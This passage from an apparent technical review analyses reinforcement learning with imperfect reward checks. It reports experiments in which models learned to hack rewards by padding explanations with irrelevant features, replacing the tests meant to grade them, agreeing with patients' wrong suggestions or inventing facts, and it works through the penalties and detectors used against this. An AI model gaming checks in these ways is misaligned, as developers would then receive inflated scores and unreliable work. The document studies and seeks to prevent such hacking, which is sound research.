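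They trained Qwen3-4B against this exact score and against seven kinds of degraded check, and also computed the exact score for every answer in the background. The rewards were graded scores instead of the acceptances and rejections considered so far, so the audit replaced F and N with two other quantities. The first, selection error, is how often the check prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. The second is whether the check scores explanations too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). The audit measured both on explanations written for the purpose, without running the model.

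The model's true score was 0.731 before training. Two values in the last column are from two runs.

| What the check rewards, or how it errs | Selection error | Direction of error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Rewards naming enough features to settle the decision | 0.21 | Optimistic | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards naming all the needed features | 0.19 | Optimistic | 0.692 |
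| Rewards stating the right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.45 | Optimistic | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.08 | Pessimistic | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.19 | Pessimistic | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.35 | Pessimistic | 0.641 |
| Uses a version of the program with one rule missing | 0.07 | Pessimistic | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.04 | Optimistic | 0.844, 0.806 |
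| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.09 | Pessimistic | 0.865 |

Arunkumar and colleagues sort the results into four outcomes. The model hacked the first two checks below the exact score by padding its explanations with irrelevant features, which neither check penalizes. It learned to name nearly every feature. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered, and it received full marks from the check. At the end of the first run against that check, the model scored 0.940 on new questions by the check, but its true score was 0.667. The explanations did not get longer, so monitoring their length would not have exposed the hack.

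The check that scored only the decision stopped providing a training signal almost immediately. The model nearly always stated the right decision, so every answer in a group earned the same reward, and 137 of 150 steps produced no update. Random misreading weakened the signal without giving the model a hack to learn. The last three checks in the table did little or no harm. They often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations in the right order, and group-relative training relies mostly on the ranking.

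To compare optimistic and pessimistic checks, Arunkumar and colleagues multiplied each check's selection error by the share of training steps that produced an update. For the same value of this product, an optimistic check lowered the true score 2.3 times as much as a pessimistic one. Using selection error alone reverses the order, with a slope of 0.60 for optimistic checks and 0.76 for pessimistic ones. The reversal comes from the check that looked only at the decision, which had the largest selection error but rarely changed the model. Without that check, the optimistic slope is 1.01.

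The comparison also can't separate the effect of optimism from the effect of being exploitable. The pessimistic checks that clearly did damage all made random errors, while the optimistic checks that did the most damage had a systematic flaw that the model could exploit. The experiment is still good evidence that exploitable optimism is dangerous.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, two models and several training setups. Padding appeared again, and the check that rewarded naming enough features lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, though the drop was clear in only seven. Optimistic errors were again more damaging by their measure, this time by a factor of 3.2, but the interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

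The size of the damage did not replicate. The damage from that check was 0.218 in the original setup but between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. Differences in numerical precision and in the number of trainable parameters did not explain the gap. The model's starting ability had some effect, perhaps because a weak model cannot exploit a flaw that a better one can. Phi-3.5-mini showed almost no damage at first, but after more preliminary training on good explanations, the damage from the same check was 0.087.

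The audit gave similar results on 14 real access-control policies, but training on those policies did not test the audit's predictions. The untrained model already explained the policies well, more than half of the training steps that used the exact score produced no update, and none of the measured damage was distinguishable from zero.

### Leaky tests that were not exploited further

Zhang looked for the same drift in a real test suite and did not find it. The experiment used 250 programming exercises from MBPP and three small models, from Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Half of the runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and the other half instead rewarded programs that passed a much larger set of extra tests for the same exercises. Each model had five runs of 400 steps with each suite.

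Compared with training on the extra tests, training on the original tests gave the Qwen model a training reward 8.37 points higher but accuracy on new exercises only 0.20 points lower, with 95% confidence that the accuracy gap is no more than 0.75 points. The share of Qwen's rewards that went to programs failing the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. This share was also flat for Llama and fell for DeepSeek. Zhang then ran the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps and again found no growth. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, but a four-point rise would probably have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

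Faulty extra tests had rejected some correct programs, which were then counted as wrong. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs counted as wrong in the Qwen runs and judged 48% to be truly wrong (interval 36% to 61%). On that estimate, about 7% of rewards went to wrong programs throughout training.

The model had an incentive to produce more wrongly accepted programs. In 12% to 14% of the groups where any program passed the original tests, all the passing programs failed the extra tests, so the update reinforced only those programs. But the rewarded errors were mostly ones that the untrained models already made. On the most common recurring error, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, which suggests that the model had not settled on a trick. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected existing mistakes rather than creating new ones.

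Zhang measured the share of rewards that go to wrong answers (1 minus precision), which can stay flat while F rises. Suppose the check accepts every right program, and 15% of rewards go to wrong programs throughout training. If the share of programs that are right grows from 40% to 60%, F rises from 12% to 26%. The KL formula also gives a flat share of rewards to wrong answers when hacks and right answers earn the same reward, because training then makes both more likely without changing the ratio between them.

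Zhang acknowledges that the result may not extend to larger models, longer tasks or longer training. The exercises were short, and a wrong program that passed one exercise's tests was usually no use on another.

### Hacks that work on many questions

The number of questions that accept the same wrong answer may explain some of the disagreement between these experiments. The word "Certainly" earned the reward on every question, as did an empty answer when the judge was one that accepted empty answers. But a bug that slips past the tests for one exercise earns nothing on the others. Li and colleagues varied how many questions accept the same wrong answer to test whether this matters.

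The task was multiplying single digits, with 64 questions and 100 possible two-digit answers. The model was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough that the probability of every answer could be calculated exactly. For each question, the check accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, so the number of accepted errors was always the same. At one extreme, the accepted wrong answer was different for every question, and at the other, it was the same for all 64.

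Before training, wrong answers held about 13% of the probability on accepted answers. After training, they held 2.5% when each question had its own wrong answer and 16% when all questions shared one, with accuracy at 97.4% and 84.0% respectively. The 16% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, and half of them ended below the starting level. With three times the learning rate, the shared wrong answer gained in all ten runs, by 60 points on average. With GRPO, wrong answers specific to one question lost 10 points and the shared one gained 66.

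This happens because the same parameters produce the answers to all the questions. When the check on one question accepts the wrong answer "37", the update makes "37" more likely on other questions too, and when a check rejects it, the update makes it less likely on all of them. If only a few questions accept a wrong answer, updates from all the others therefore work against it. As a rough rule, the updates favor a wrong answer if the share of its probability that falls on questions accepting it is larger than the model's current pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so a hack can spread early and decline later. When Li and colleagues gave every question its own copy of the model, the number of questions that shared a wrong answer no longer mattered.

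Li and colleagues suggest that Zhang's bugs, which were specific to single exercises, belong near the suppressed end of this range, and that hacks such as editing the test file belong at the other end. They have not tested this hypothesis on a language model, and Zhang's results only partly fit it. The share of rewards going to wrong programs shrank for the DeepSeek model but stayed level for the other two. The effect also depends on the learning rate. At the two highest rates, even wrong answers specific to one question increased in every run.

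A final experiment compared two ways of repairing a check. The faulty check accepted one wrong answer on all 64 questions, plus a second wrong answer that was different for each question. One repair removed the shared error and the other removed the 64 separate ones, so both eliminated the same number of wrong acceptances and left the same F over the possible answers. Removing the shared error led to 98.7% accuracy, and removing the separate ones led to 90.9%. At three times the learning rate, the difference grew to 38 points. The average reward was at least 0.973 after either repair, so a developer could not have used it to tell which repair had worked better.

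## What does a model learn when right answers are rejected?

When the check rejects a right answer but accepts another answer in the group, the rejected answer's reward falls below the group's average, and the update makes that answer less likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical case, in which a rule-based check marks the answer 12/36 wrong because the key has 1/3.

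### How the update treats a rejected right answer

Suppose a model samples eight answers to a question and six of them are right. The check rejects both wrong answers but also two of the right ones. Four answers then earn a reward of 1 and four earn 0, so the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5.

| Answers | Advantage with a perfect check | Advantage with this check |
|---|---|---|
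| Four right answers that the check accepts | +0.58 | +1.00 |
| Two right answers that the check rejects | +0.58 | −1.00 |
| Two wrong answers | −1.73 | −1.00 |

The update pushes the two rejected right answers down as hard as the wrong ones. The other four right answers gain more than they would with a perfect check, because fewer answers are rewarded. Right answers still have a positive advantage on average (+0.33), so the model learns something from the group, but the gap in average advantage between right and wrong answers shrinks from 2.31 to 1.33.

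If the check rejects all six right answers, the model learns nothing from the group, although it mostly answered correctly.

Wrong rejections also create updates where there should be none. If all eight answers in a group are right, a perfect check gives them equal rewards and the model doesn't change. If the check rejects one of the eight, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. One example check (N = 0.05) rejects at least one answer in 34% of such groups, and three in series do so in 71%. As the model gets better at a question, a larger share of its updates comes from wrong rejections.

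Random rejections penalize different answers each time, so they add noise and slow learning but don't push the model in any consistent direction. If the check always rejects the same kind of right answer, such as unreduced fractions, the penalties add up and the model stops giving that kind of answer.

### The same error in filtering and in reinforcement learning

Developers can also use a check without penalties. In self-distillation, a model samples many answers, and the developer trains it to imitate the ones that pass the check. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, compared the two kinds of error in this setting and then with GRPO.

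The first experiments showed how much a filter's wrong acceptances matter. A model with 14 billion parameters wrote complete projects for the Godot game engine, and the filter kept those that launched without errors. On types of game that were not in the training data, one round of training with this filter raised the share of projects that launched from 8.8% to 13.6%, and three rounds raised it to 42.2%. After one round with a lenient filter, which had accepted 887 of 888 candidates, the share was 8.6%, no better than before training.

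They then separated the effects of the two errors on APPS, a collection of programming problems with unit tests. They sampled 48 programs per problem from Qwen3-4B and built several training sets of 944 programs each. Every set had the same number of programs for each problem, and only the filter's errors differed. Hiding three quarters of the right programs changed accuracy on new problems by −0.03 points (95% interval −0.74 to +0.63). Filling a quarter of the training set with wrong programs lowered accuracy by 1.58 points (0.95 to 2.23). Using half as many wrong programs, while also hiding some right ones, lowered it by 0.87 points, about as much as expected from the wrong programs alone.

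Hiding right programs was harmless because other right programs took their place. A problem with many right programs in the sample can lose most of them and still fill its places in the training set. Enough programs must be sampled, though, because a problem drops out of training if the filter hides all its right programs. In a separate comparison with a strict filter, sampling 32 programs per problem instead of 8 raised accuracy by 1.62 points with no change in the size of the training set. The two error rates are also shares of different totals, since the 25% is the share of the training set that was wrong and the 75% is N, the share of right answers that the filter rejected.

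In the GRPO experiment, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues properly matched the error rates of two checks. One had F = 0.25 and no wrong rejections, and the other had N = 0.25 and no wrong acceptances, so J was 0.75 for both. They trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on 50 problems that it solved on 25% to 75% of attempts. They used groups of eight and ran the training eight times with each check.

| | No errors | F = 0.25 | N = 0.25 |
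|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which every answer got the same reward | 48.8% | 36.7% | 14.1% |
| Average size of the gradient | 0.293 | 0.318 | 0.405 |
| Model's own answers, scored by the error-free check | 0.696 | 0.629 | 0.608 |

The check with wrong rejections produced the largest updates and the lowest success. Much of the extra gradient came from groups that should have produced none. When all eight answers in a group are right, a check that rejects each right answer with probability N = 0.25 accepts all of them only 10% of the time, so most of these groups produce updates that penalize right answers. They produce no update under a check whose only error is accepting wrong answers.

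Filtering removes a wrongly rejected answer from the training data, while GRPO keeps it and gives it a negative weight. Accepting a wrong answer does harm in both settings, because the model learns to imitate that answer under filtering and is rewarded for it under GRPO.

The evidence that wrong rejections are worse than wrong acceptances in GRPO is weak. On 150 new problems, the models trained with wrong rejections scored 1.90 points lower than those trained with wrong acceptances, but the interval runs from 5.08 points lower to 0.96 points higher. Even on the training problems, the scores of 0.629 and 0.608 differ by only about one standard error if the runs are treated as independent, though both are clearly below 0.696.

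Rad and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their own runs and warn that wrong acceptances are especially dangerous at a given J. Both results can fit the advantage formula. Rad and colleagues' model solved well under half of its problems, and at that success rate wrong acceptances shrink the advantage gap more than wrong rejections do. At 70% right, close to where Zhou, Jiang and colleagues' models ended, wrong rejections shrink it more. The gap there is 1.50 with N = 0.25 and 1.80 with F = 0.25.

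### Adapting to the check, and losing ability

Some of what a model learns from wrong rejections is harmless. If the check rejects 12/36 and accepts 1/3, the model learns to reduce its fractions. Gupta and Joshi describe models that learned to append the LaTeX command for a boxed answer because Math-Verify, a popular answer-matching program, looks for it. These changes leave the reasoning intact, and accuracy recovers once the model consistently writes answers in a form the check accepts. That is why rejecting a format or a language mostly just delayed training in experiments by Egashira and colleagues.

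Accuracy can miss some drawbacks of adapting, though. A model that switches to Chinese to get past a check still solves the problems, but it is less useful to someone who asked in English. A model also has to produce the accepted form often enough to learn it. If only 1% of its right answers are in that form, a group of eight right answers contains an accepted one less than 8% of the time. Until a group does, the model gets no reward for its right answers.

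Rejecting right answers causes a real loss when the model can't get them accepted by changing their form, as when a check rejects every right answer to one type of question. A check may also reject a valid but unusual method. The model can keep its accuracy by using the common method, but it loses an approach that might have worked on questions where the common one fails.

Noisy rewards can also damage abilities that the training task doesn't use. Cai and colleagues trained models on mathematics, and Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% when the noise in the rewards went uncorrected. That drop is much too large to be explained by a change in the format of the mathematics answers. But Cai and colleagues studied wrong acceptances as well as wrong rejections, so the drop can't be attributed to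 rejections alone.

### Hard questions lose the most right answers

A check's average N can look tolerable even if it rejects half of the right answers to the questions where the model has most to learn. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models as checks on one another's answers, without an answer key, across 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The researchers measured each problem's difficulty by sampling 64 answers from each model and calculating the share that were right.

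The checks accepted more of the right answers as problems got easier, in every domain and for nearly every model. How well they caught wrong answers had no consistent relationship with difficulty. According to Gupta and Joshi, the checks in this study rejected 49.0% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues traced some of these wrong rejections to how language models check answers. Without an answer key, the model often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the one it is checking. Its own solution is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem, and the model then rejects a right answer because the two disagree. In the hard group, 39.1% of the wrong rejections contained a mistake of this kind.

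Rare successes therefore often go unrewarded during training. If a model gets a question right 10% of the time, 57% of its groups of eight answers contain at least one right answer. With N at 49%, only 34% of groups contain a right answer that the check accepts. Three such checks in series would reject 87% of right answers if they erred independently, and only 10% of groups would then contain an accepted right answer. If the checks shared some mistakes, the combined N would be lower, but not below 49%.

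J can also turn negative on hard questions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. J is twice that figure minus 1. On mathematics problems that the models solved 10% to 30% of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 even for the strongest checks, so J was about 0.3. On verbal reasoning problems of the same difficulty, balanced accuracy was below 0.5, so J was negative. By Rad and colleagues' formula, training with such a check would make the model worse on those problems while improving it on easier ones.

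These checks were not used in training. The explanation also doesn't apply to a check with an answer key, which doesn't need to solve the problem. A key-based check may still reject more answers on hard questions if their answers are more complicated, such as intervals or nested roots, but this would have to be measured separately.

### Correcting the reward for a known error rate

If a developer knows how often a check errs, the training algorithm can compensate for the errors. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. One of them, backward correction, uses the same idea as El Mansouri and colleagues' adjustment, which replaces each reward with (reward − F)/J.

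In the earlier group of eight, the check rejected two of six right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so N is 1/3, F is 0 and J is 2/3. In Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the uncorrected advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Dividing by J makes them +0.75 and −0.75. Right answers now average +0.25 and wrong ones −0.75, as they would with a perfect check. The correction fixes the average by rewarding the accepted right answers more, but it also penalizes the two rejected ones more, moving them from −0.5 to −0.75.

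The correction works when rejections are random, because an answer that is under-rewarded in one group is likely to be over-rewarded in another. However, it adds noise, which grows as J shrinks. At J = 0.1, the correction multiplies every advantage by ten.

Standard GRPO cancels this correction because dividing by the standard deviation removes any rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also estimate what the standard deviation would have been without errors and divide by that instead. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K with F = 0.20 and N = 0.10. Accuracy was 75.7% without correction, 75.4% with only the rewards corrected, and 77.9% with both steps, close to the 78.4% from clean rewards.

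The corrections also helped with real reward models. Correcting for AceMath-7B-RM's frequent rejection of right answers raised Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2%. Three other pairings of model and reward model on the same dataset gained 2.3 to 4.5 points with Dr. GRPO. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepts 53% of wrong answers, one model gained 1.5 points and another gained 0.1.

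Cai and colleagues' forward correction needs only N. It relies on the fact that adding the same amount to every answer's reward leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. Penalizing wrong answers while leaving right ones alone therefore has the same average effect as rewarding right answers. One set of weights that achieves this is +N for each accepted answer and −(1 − N) for each rejected one. The averages are then

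right answers: (1 − N) × N − N × (1 − N) = 0

wrong answers: F × N − (1 − F) × (1 − N) = −J

The rewards and penalties on right answers cancel, and wrong answers still get a penalty of J. F affects the size of that penalty, but the developer can choose the weights without knowing F.

Both methods depend on good estimates. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training questions and altered half of the correct answers to make wrong ones. This gave them 747 correct and 747 wrong answers, which they calculated was enough to estimate J to within about 0.11. Cai and colleagues estimate N during training by sending some of the answers that a rule-based check rejects to a small language model. Gupta and Joshi put the share at about 10%. If the small model is too lenient, it will accept some wrong answers as correct and overestimate N.

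In a test where rejections depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checks, Cai and colleagues' methods gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

Using a single N for all questions works poorly when the check rejects right answers mostly on hard ones. Suppose a check accepts no wrong answers, rejects no right answers on easy questions and rejects half of them on hard questions. If the sample used to estimate N contains equally many right answers of both kinds, the estimate is 25%. Dividing by the resulting J of 0.75 makes the updates on easy questions a third too large and leaves those on hard questions a third too small. The model still gets half as much signal from hard questions as from easy ones, as it did before rescaling. Rescaling also has no effect on groups in which the check rejects every answer.

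The forward correction also failed in a study of wrong answer keys that Gupta and Joshi cite, even when the researchers gave it the true error rates. They had replaced some reference answers with the model's own mistakes, so on those questions the check rejected every right answer and rewarded one specific wrong answer. Training on these keys lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. These errors repeat every time a question comes up, so giving extra reward to other answers doesn't offset them. Neither correction has been tested against wrong acceptances that the model can learn to exploit.

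### Why training on penalties alone can work

One result seems to suggest that penalties are mostly helpful. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems, discarding every right answer and penalizing wrong ones. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. "256 tries" is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 256 attempts, which falls if training makes its answers too uniform.

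| Training | MATH, one try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, one try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Rewards for right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Penalties for wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

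Penalties alone did almost as well as GRPO on the first try and kept more variety in the answers. (AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.) The forward correction's logic explains part of these results, since penalizing wrong answers and rewarding right ones have the same effect on average. The methods differ in variety because of how each uses a limited sample of answers.

Zhu and colleagues calculated that penalizing a token with probability π lowers its score in proportion to π(1 − π) and raises every other token's score in proportion to π times that token's own probability. Suppose a model chooses between a right token with probability 60%, a common wrong one with 30% and a rare wrong one with 10%. Penalizing the common wrong token lowers its score by 0.21 units and raises the right token's by 0.18. The right token gets most of the increase, even though the model wasn't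 shown a right answer, because it was already much more probable than the rare wrong token.

The same calculation gives a very different result if the check wrongly rejects the right token. That token's score drops by 0.24 units, and 0.18 of that goes to the common wrong token. Penalties work well when the rejected answers are wrong and the model already leans towards the right ones. Zhu and colleagues penalized answers that their check marked wrong, and did not test what happens when some right answers are penalized too.

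If errors are random, training on penalties alone would still work on average as long as J is positive, because wrong answers would be penalized at a rate of 1 − F and right answers at a rate of N, and J is the difference. But some rejected answers may affect training more than others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret in which models learned much more from near-miss wrong answers than from random wrong ones. A rejected right answer is more like a near miss than a random mistake, so penalizing it might also have an unusually strong effect, though nobody appears to have measured this.

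The models and the length of training also limit how far the result applies. Random rewards have raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH problems too, so some of its improvement there may not depend on correct penalties. Zhu and colleagues included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the published version, but note that their main experiments used models with strong reasoning ability. They also found that performance declined after hundreds of steps of training on penalties alone, and that a small reward for right answers prevented this.

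Accurate checks stop penalizing a model once it no longer makes mistakes on a question, but checks that wrongly reject right answers continue to penalize it. Even if a model answered every question correctly, one example check would penalize 5% of its answers, and three in series would penalize 14%.

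## Should a flagged answer get zero, a penalty, or be left out of training?

When a hack detector flags an answer, the developer can set its reward to zero, subtract a penalty from its reward, or leave the answer out of training. A series stack sets the reward to zero. This does little harm to a wrongly flagged answer, but hacking can still earn more reward than honest attempts on questions that the model seldom solves. A large enough penalty removes that advantage, but it also lowers the reward for honest answers that the detector flags by mistake. Leaving flagged answers out of training avoids penalizing the honest ones, but it doesn't discourage hacking.

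### What each response does to the group

Suppose a group of eight answers contains two that are right, two hacks that pass the tests and four honest attempts that fail, and the detector flags both hacks. In the penalty row, the developer subtracts 2 from each hack's reward, which leaves it at −1.

| Response to the flag | Right answers | Hacks | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
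| Zero | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Penalty of 2 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Left out | +1.41 | no update | −0.71 |

A caught hack counts the same as an honest failure if it gets zero, and as worse than one if it gets the penalty. If the developer leaves the hacks out, only the other six answers count toward the average.

The choice matters more on a question the model can't solve. Suppose the group has two hacks and six honest failures, and the detector flags only one of the hacks.

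| Response to the flag | Missed hack | Caught hack | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Penalty of 2 | +2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |
| Left out | +2.45 | no update | −0.41 |

If the flagged answer gets zero, the update toward the missed hack is seven times as strong as the update away from the caught one. If the two hacks are alike, the model learns to hack. With the penalty, the two updates cancel.

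The numbers are the same if both passing answers are right and the detector wrongly flags one. Giving the flagged answer zero or leaving it out still favors right answers on balance, but penalizing it cancels what the model would have learned from the unflagged one.

### When does hacking pay more than trying?

A hack becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the group's. While hacks are rare, the group's average is close to what an honest attempt earns, so a developer can compare the average rewards of hacks and honest attempts. Let s be the share of honest attempts that solve the question, T the share of right answers that the other checks accept, and a the chance that a hack passes those checks. The detector flags a share h of honest answers and a share d of hacks. A pass earns 1, and each flag subtracts a penalty c.

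honest attempt = s × T − h × c

hack = a − d × c

If a flag sets the reward to zero instead, an honest attempt earns s × T × (1 − h) and a hack earns a × (1 − d).

The table assumes that the hack always passes the other checks, that T = 0.95, and that the detector catches 80% of hacks and flags 5% of honest answers, as in the example.

| Response to the flag | Hack earns | Honest attempt earns, 10% solved | Honest attempt earns, 30% solved | Trying pays more if the model solves |
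|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.095 | 0.285 | never |
| Zero | 0.20 | 0.090 | 0.271 | over 22% |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.20 | 0.045 | 0.235 | over 26% |
| Penalty of 2 | −0.60 | −0.005 | 0.185 | any share |

Subtracting a penalty equal to the reward leaves this hack with zero, the same as setting its reward to zero. But the penalty also lowers the score of honest attempts that fail and are flagged, which zeroing does not. A penalty deters hacks more than zeroing only if it is larger than the reward.

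On a question that the model never solves, an honest attempt earns more reward than a hack only if the penalty c exceeds a/(d − h). The denominator is the detector's J, which is 0.75 in the example, so the penalty must exceed 1.33. If a detector flags hacks and honest attempts equally often, no penalty can deter hacking.

Hard questions lower s, and wrong rejections lower T, so both reduce the expected reward for honest effort but not for a hack. On the hardest questions in the study of language-model checks described earlier, N was 49%. If T is 0.51 and flagged answers get zero, an honest attempt at a question the model solves 30% of the time earns 0.145 on average, less than the hack's 0.20. The model would have to solve the question in 41% of attempts for honest effort to earn more.

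Adding checks in series has a similar but smaller effect. Three example checks lower T to 0.857 and raise the break-even point from 22% to 25%, if the hack falls in a blind spot they all share. If the added checks together catch half the hacks the detector misses, the hack earns 0.10 and the break-even point falls to 12%.

### Penalties from detectors with random errors

Wong and colleagues compared these responses in three environments where Qwen3-4B starts hacking during training without being prompted to. In the coding environment, a program can replace the tests meant to grade it. The medical environment gives half the reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The third asks for short biographies and gives double weight to the amount of detail, which leads the model to invent facts. They ran every setting ten times with different random seeds.

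Their simulated detectors, with randomly flipped labels, worked in the coding environment. A program there earns 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and a flag subtracts 3. With a 90% accurate detector, a hack earns an average of

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

When hacking took off, the model was solving about 35% of the problems, so an honest attempt earned

0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The same calculation gives the payoffs for other detectors and for the model's starting solve rate of about 20%.

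| Detector accuracy | Hack | Honest attempt, 20% solved | Honest attempt, 35% solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 2.00 | −0.40 | 0.05 |

At the start of training, hacking earns the same average reward as trying to solve the task, even with the 90% detector. With the 70% detector, hacking earns about twice as much as trying when the solve rate is 35%. The results broadly fit this pattern, with more accurate simulated detectors leading to less hacking and better programs. Realistic detectors did worse than simulated ones of the same or lower accuracy because the model could learn the patterns in their errors.

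The payoffs are averages over questions of very different difficulty. On a question that the model never solves, an honest attempt earns 0.2 with the 90% detector, and a hack still earns four times as much. By the formula above, the penalty would have to exceed 3.75 for the honest attempt to earn more.

### How large should the penalty be?

Wong and colleagues also varied the penalty, setting it at half, one or two times the reward for a correct program. At half, a caught hack still received a reward of 2.0, four times as much as an honest attempt that failed, and the penalty did nothing to stop hacking. Larger penalties prevented more hacking. Across their settings, the share of runs that hacked fell as the average penalty grew relative to the rest of the reward (correlation −0.65).

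The largest penalties caused a different failure. In one setting, every answer received a penalty proportional to the detector's score, up to twice the reward for a correct program. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped solving problems and gave worthless answers, such as a program that returned its input. By then, most flags were false alarms on honest attempts. The worthless answers received almost no penalty, so they ranked above honest failures and the updates reinforced them. Heavier penalties also increased the pressure on the model to adapt to the detector.

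Two other papers also found that small penalties leave an incentive to hack. *HACKTRACE* (2026) multiplies a detector's score between 0 and 1 by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward for passing visible tests. With a weight of 1, a hack that scores 0.9 still gets a reward of 0.1, which can be more than an honest failure gets. After 120 steps of training Qwen3-8B at that weight, 30% to 39% of passing answers were hacks, depending on which of two detectors was used. At a weight of 0.5, the shares were 53% and 81%. Even with a weight of 10, hacks were back up to 46% of passing answers by step 240 when the detector was a simple text classifier.

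*Countdown-Code* (2026) applied a flat penalty to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had learned hacks by imitating examples before reinforcement learning. The penalty let the model's true performance recover. Raising the penalty cut the hacking rate from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside the training task, and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems.

### Leaving flagged answers out

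Wong and colleagues call leaving flagged answers out of training "screening". Their version removes a flagged answer from both the group's average and the update. Hacking still took over in four of ten coding runs, even when the detector's labels were perfect.

An answer was labeled a hack only if it replaced the tests and failed the real ones. Programs that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training and earned the full reward, so the updates reinforced replacing tests. Penalizing the answers labeled as hacks would have worked against this, but screening removed them before they could affect the updates.

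An imperfect detector also lets some full hacks through. Training then favors hacking at any solve rate below 100%, because a missed hack earns the full reward and a caught one carries no penalty. If the detector catches 80% of hacks, only a fifth of them contribute to the update, so hacking still spreads, but more slowly.

False alarms do much less harm when flagged answers are left out of training. In the medical environment, the best setup with a probe (a small classifier run on the model's internal activations) caught 75% of hacks and flagged 48% of other answers in a test on separate data. A penalty on nearly half of honest answers would have overwhelmed the reward for correct advice. With screening and an easier set of questions, the rate of hacking fell by 22.4 points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and performance fell by only 1.2 points. However, screening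 leaves a smaller sample because many groups lose most of their answers.

Screening did not always help. It brought no benefit with language-model judges in the coding environment, and it made hacking slightly worse with the probe in the biography environment.

Removing hacks before reinforcement learning begins can work much better. In *Countdown-Code*, the researchers deleted every hack from the examples the model was to imitate, then ran the same reinforcement learning without a penalty. Hacking stayed near zero for the whole run because the model had not picked up the hack from those examples. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own examples, and one missed hack is enough for the reward to start reinforcing it.

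### The same choice for truncated answers

Developers face a similar choice when an answer hits the length limit. The limit works like another check in series, rejecting every unfinished answer, including those on the way to a right result. Developers usually score these answers as wrong. This is called a penalty in papers, but it corresponds to zero in the terms used here.

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that penalizing truncated answers confuses the model, because sound reasoning can be punished for its length alone. When the researchers left truncated answers out of the update, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 36. They later added a length penalty that is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then falls linearly to −1 at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens gets a reward of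 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This penalty raised the score from 38 to 41.

Whether it is better to penalize truncated answers or leave them out of training seems to depend on how often the length limit cuts off good answers. NVIDIA's *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared the two treatments in four stages of training with increasing limits. At about 8,000 tokens, the limit initially cut off about 30% of answers, and leaving them out clearly helped. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 and had disappeared by 24,000. At 32,000, penalizing them worked better, with 63.5% against 62.3% on AIME 2025 and 48.0% against 45.1% on a programming benchmark. The AIME gap is close to sampling noise, but the programming gap is larger. The penalty also taught the model to be more concise.

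Leaving truncated answers out can make truncation more common. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* gives the reason in one equation, since truncated answers earn nothing:

average reward = share of answers finished × average reward of finished answers

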